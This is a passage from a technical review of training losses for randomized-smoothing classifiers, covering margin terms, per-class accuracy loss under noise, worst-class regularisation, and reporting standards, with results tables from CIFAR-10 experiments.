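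Comparing distributions often gives no ranking, because the curves of two methods may cross. If a particular radius is needed, Sun and colleagues suggest comparing the best certified accuracy that each method reaches there at any σ. The specialised methods look better on this comparison. On CIFAR-10, CAT-RS beats Gaussian training by 68.1% to 66.7% at radius 0.25, by 58.8% to 50.0% at 0.5 and by 38.5% to 23.8% at 1.0. Gaussian training has a clear lead only at radius 0, with 81.3% against 76.3%. The specialised methods have therefore made real progress at larger radii, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, but they have lost smoothed accuracy.

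### Margin terms that ignore mistakes

Some margin losses have a similar bias built in. MACER's hinge applies only when the soft vote is correct, and UniT's margin term is zero when the head mislabels the text. These terms therefore train the network only on inputs it already gets right, and only cross-entropy trains it on its mistakes.

The MACER experiments give some evidence of the consequences. Zhai and colleagues varied the hinge's weight λ on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5:

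| λ | Smoothed accuracy (%) | Certified at radius 1.0 (%) | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69 | 21 | 0.515 |
| 1 | 68 | 33 | 0.662 |
| 2 | 70 | 36 | 0.709 |
| 4 | 66 | 37 | 0.726 |
| 8 | 62 | 37 | 0.700 |
| 16 | 60 | 36 | 0.711 |

Up to λ = 2, the hinge raised certified accuracy without a clear loss of smoothed accuracy. Raising λ from 2 to 16 left the average certified radius almost unchanged but lowered smoothed accuracy by ten points. At σ = 0.25, smoothed accuracy fell less, from 82% to 78% over the same range of λ.

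The experiment did not test a hinge that also acts on mistakes, so it cannot show that switching the term off caused the loss. The idea that UniT's margin term neglects hard texts is only an inference, and there appears to be no published comparison of the distribution of p_A with and without the term. UniT did worse on film reviews when the term also penalised mistakes. Its floor also makes the term favour the very easiest texts less than a reward for ever larger margins would. Nguyen and colleagues' margin loss does not have the restriction.

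### Shrinking decision regions

Lost accuracy may also fall mainly on a few classes. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021) show in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* that smoothing itself can cause this by shrinking some decision regions (the sets of inputs that receive a given label).

Suppose a class occupies a wedge with a 90-degree corner in a plane. Only a quarter of the noisy copies of a point at the corner land inside the wedge, so in a two-class problem the smoothed classifier assigns that point to the other class. The smoothed region therefore starts some distance inside the corner, and Mohapatra and colleagues prove that for cone-shaped regions this distance is proportional to σ. With two classes, smoothing shrinks any cone-shaped region narrower than a half-space.

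A bounded region can disappear altogether. In d dimensions, noise usually has a length close to σ√d. If a class occupies a ball of radius r and σ√d is well above r, most noisy copies of even the ball's centre land outside it. By the theorem, with c classes the region is certain to vanish once σ exceeds r√(c/d). For a ball of radius 1 and two classes, the calculated vanishing point is σ = 0.651 in 3 dimensions and 0.141 in 50.

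If pixel values run from 0 to 1, all valid images fit in a ball of radius √d/2. A class whose decision region lies entirely inside that ball would have no certifiable inputs at σ = 0.708 or above. Trained networks evidently avoid this extreme case, since they certify some images of every CIFAR-10 class at σ = 1.0 or assign them the right label at least part of the time, but the gap between classes grows with σ. Mohapatra and colleagues trained networks on noisy CIFAR-10 images and measured smoothed accuracy for each class:

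| σ | Lowest class accuracy (%) | Highest class accuracy (%) | Average radius, all images | Average radius, correct images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8 | 93.4 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 55.4 | 89.2 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| 0.50 | 42.4 | 81.9 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 1.00 | 20.8 | 72.8 | 0.50 | 1.07 |
| 3.00 | 1.2 | 41.0 | 0.32 | 1.80 |

As σ increases from 0.25 to 1.0, the average radius over all images rises from 0.42 to 0.50, while accuracy on the worst class falls from 55.4% to 20.8%. The average radius over only the correctly labelled images is even more misleading, because it keeps rising as the classifier mislabels more images. At σ = 1.0, accuracy is 22% for cats and 68% for ships.

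Some classes are harder to classify even without noise. Mohapatra and colleagues tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network whose accuracy ranged from 78% to 96% across classes. That gap was 18 points, compared with 52 points for the smoothed classifier at σ = 1.0.

Training on noisy images reduces the problem at low noise levels because it enlarges the regions of compact classes. At high noise levels, it can enlarge some of these regions so much that they displace others. Using more noisy copies per image did not reliably help. At σ = 0.5, the lowest class accuracy was 46% with one copy, 52% with 25 and 0% with 50. The 0% result could reflect a failed training run, so it needs repeating.

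These experiments used Gaussian training. Specialised losses might widen the gaps further if hard inputs are concentrated in hard classes such as cats, but the comparisons of those losses report only overall scores.

### Regularising for the worst class

*Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a loss that targets the worst class. The loss uses a confusion matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the share of class j that the smoothed classifier labels as class i. The diagonal is set to zero, so column j adds up to the error rate of class j. The worst class's error is therefore the largest column sum, which is at most √c times the matrix's largest singular value, where c is the number of classes.

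Jin and colleagues call this quantity the largest eigenvalue, but they calculate it by singular value decomposition, which can give a different value. If a classifier labels 40% of cats "dog" and makes no other errors, the largest singular value is 0.4 but the largest eigenvalue is 0.

One pass through the training data works as follows:

1. Estimate the confusion matrix from 100 noise samples.
2. Calculate how much each entry affects the largest singular value.
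3. For each image that belongs to one of these entries, add an extra loss on its noisy copies, weighted by the effect of that entry.

The extra loss therefore acts on confusions between classes, whereas MACER's hinge loss acts only on correctly classified images. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's CIFAR-10 networks for ten passes over the training data. The figures are certified accuracies in per cent, before and after fine-tuning.

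| σ | Radius | All classes | Worst class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.25 | 58.6 → 59.4 | 26 → 30 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 60.0 → 60.0 | 32 → 42 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 42.8 → 43.8 | 20 → 24 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 54.6 → 54.6 | 26 → 34 |
| 0.50 | 0.5 | 41.4 → 41.2 | 14 → 20 |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 23.4 → 23.6 | 2 → 4 |

Worst-class accuracy rose in every row, with almost no change in overall accuracy. But each class had only 50 test images, so one image changes a class's accuracy by two percentage points, and the largest gain is five images. The rows also share test images, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent tests would be. The best rival method reached 36% worst-class accuracy at σ = 0.25 and radius 0.25.

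On Tiny-ImageNet, smoothed accuracy for the class that did worst with the original network rose from 26% to 32% after fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues tested the same class both times, so a different class could have become the worst one. A class picked for its low score may also improve partly by chance.

### What a fair report contains

A report on a training loss for smoothed classifiers should include:

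- Base accuracy and smoothed accuracy as separate figures. Published comparisons of these losses usually omit base accuracy.
- Certified accuracy at several radii, including small ones, for every σ, together with the number of samples and α. A table of the best result at each radius is also useful, but it can combine networks that nobody could use at the same time. Dual Randomized Smoothing, by Sun and colleagues, avoids this problem.
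- The distribution of p_A for the correct label, so that readers can see which inputs gained and lost votes and work out results for other sample sizes.
- Smoothed and certified accuracy for each class, with the number of test images. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) recommends certified accuracy because a classifier that always predicts the majority class cannot score highly unless it is also correct. With unbalanced data it often is correct. If 95% of network connections are harmless, labelling everything harmless gives 95% certified accuracy and detects no attacks.
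- Results from several random seeds. Over three runs on CIFAR-10, the overall certified accuracies in Sun and colleagues' study had standard deviations below half a point. The lowest class accuracy in Mohapatra and colleagues' experiments had a standard deviation of up to 4.8 points, so claims about individual classes need more runs.
- A Gaussian training baseline with the same network, number of noisy copies, training time and effort spent on tuning. Using four noisy copies per image, Sun and colleagues' baseline reached 81.3% smoothed accuracy at σ = 0.25, more than six points above the one in the original MACER comparison.
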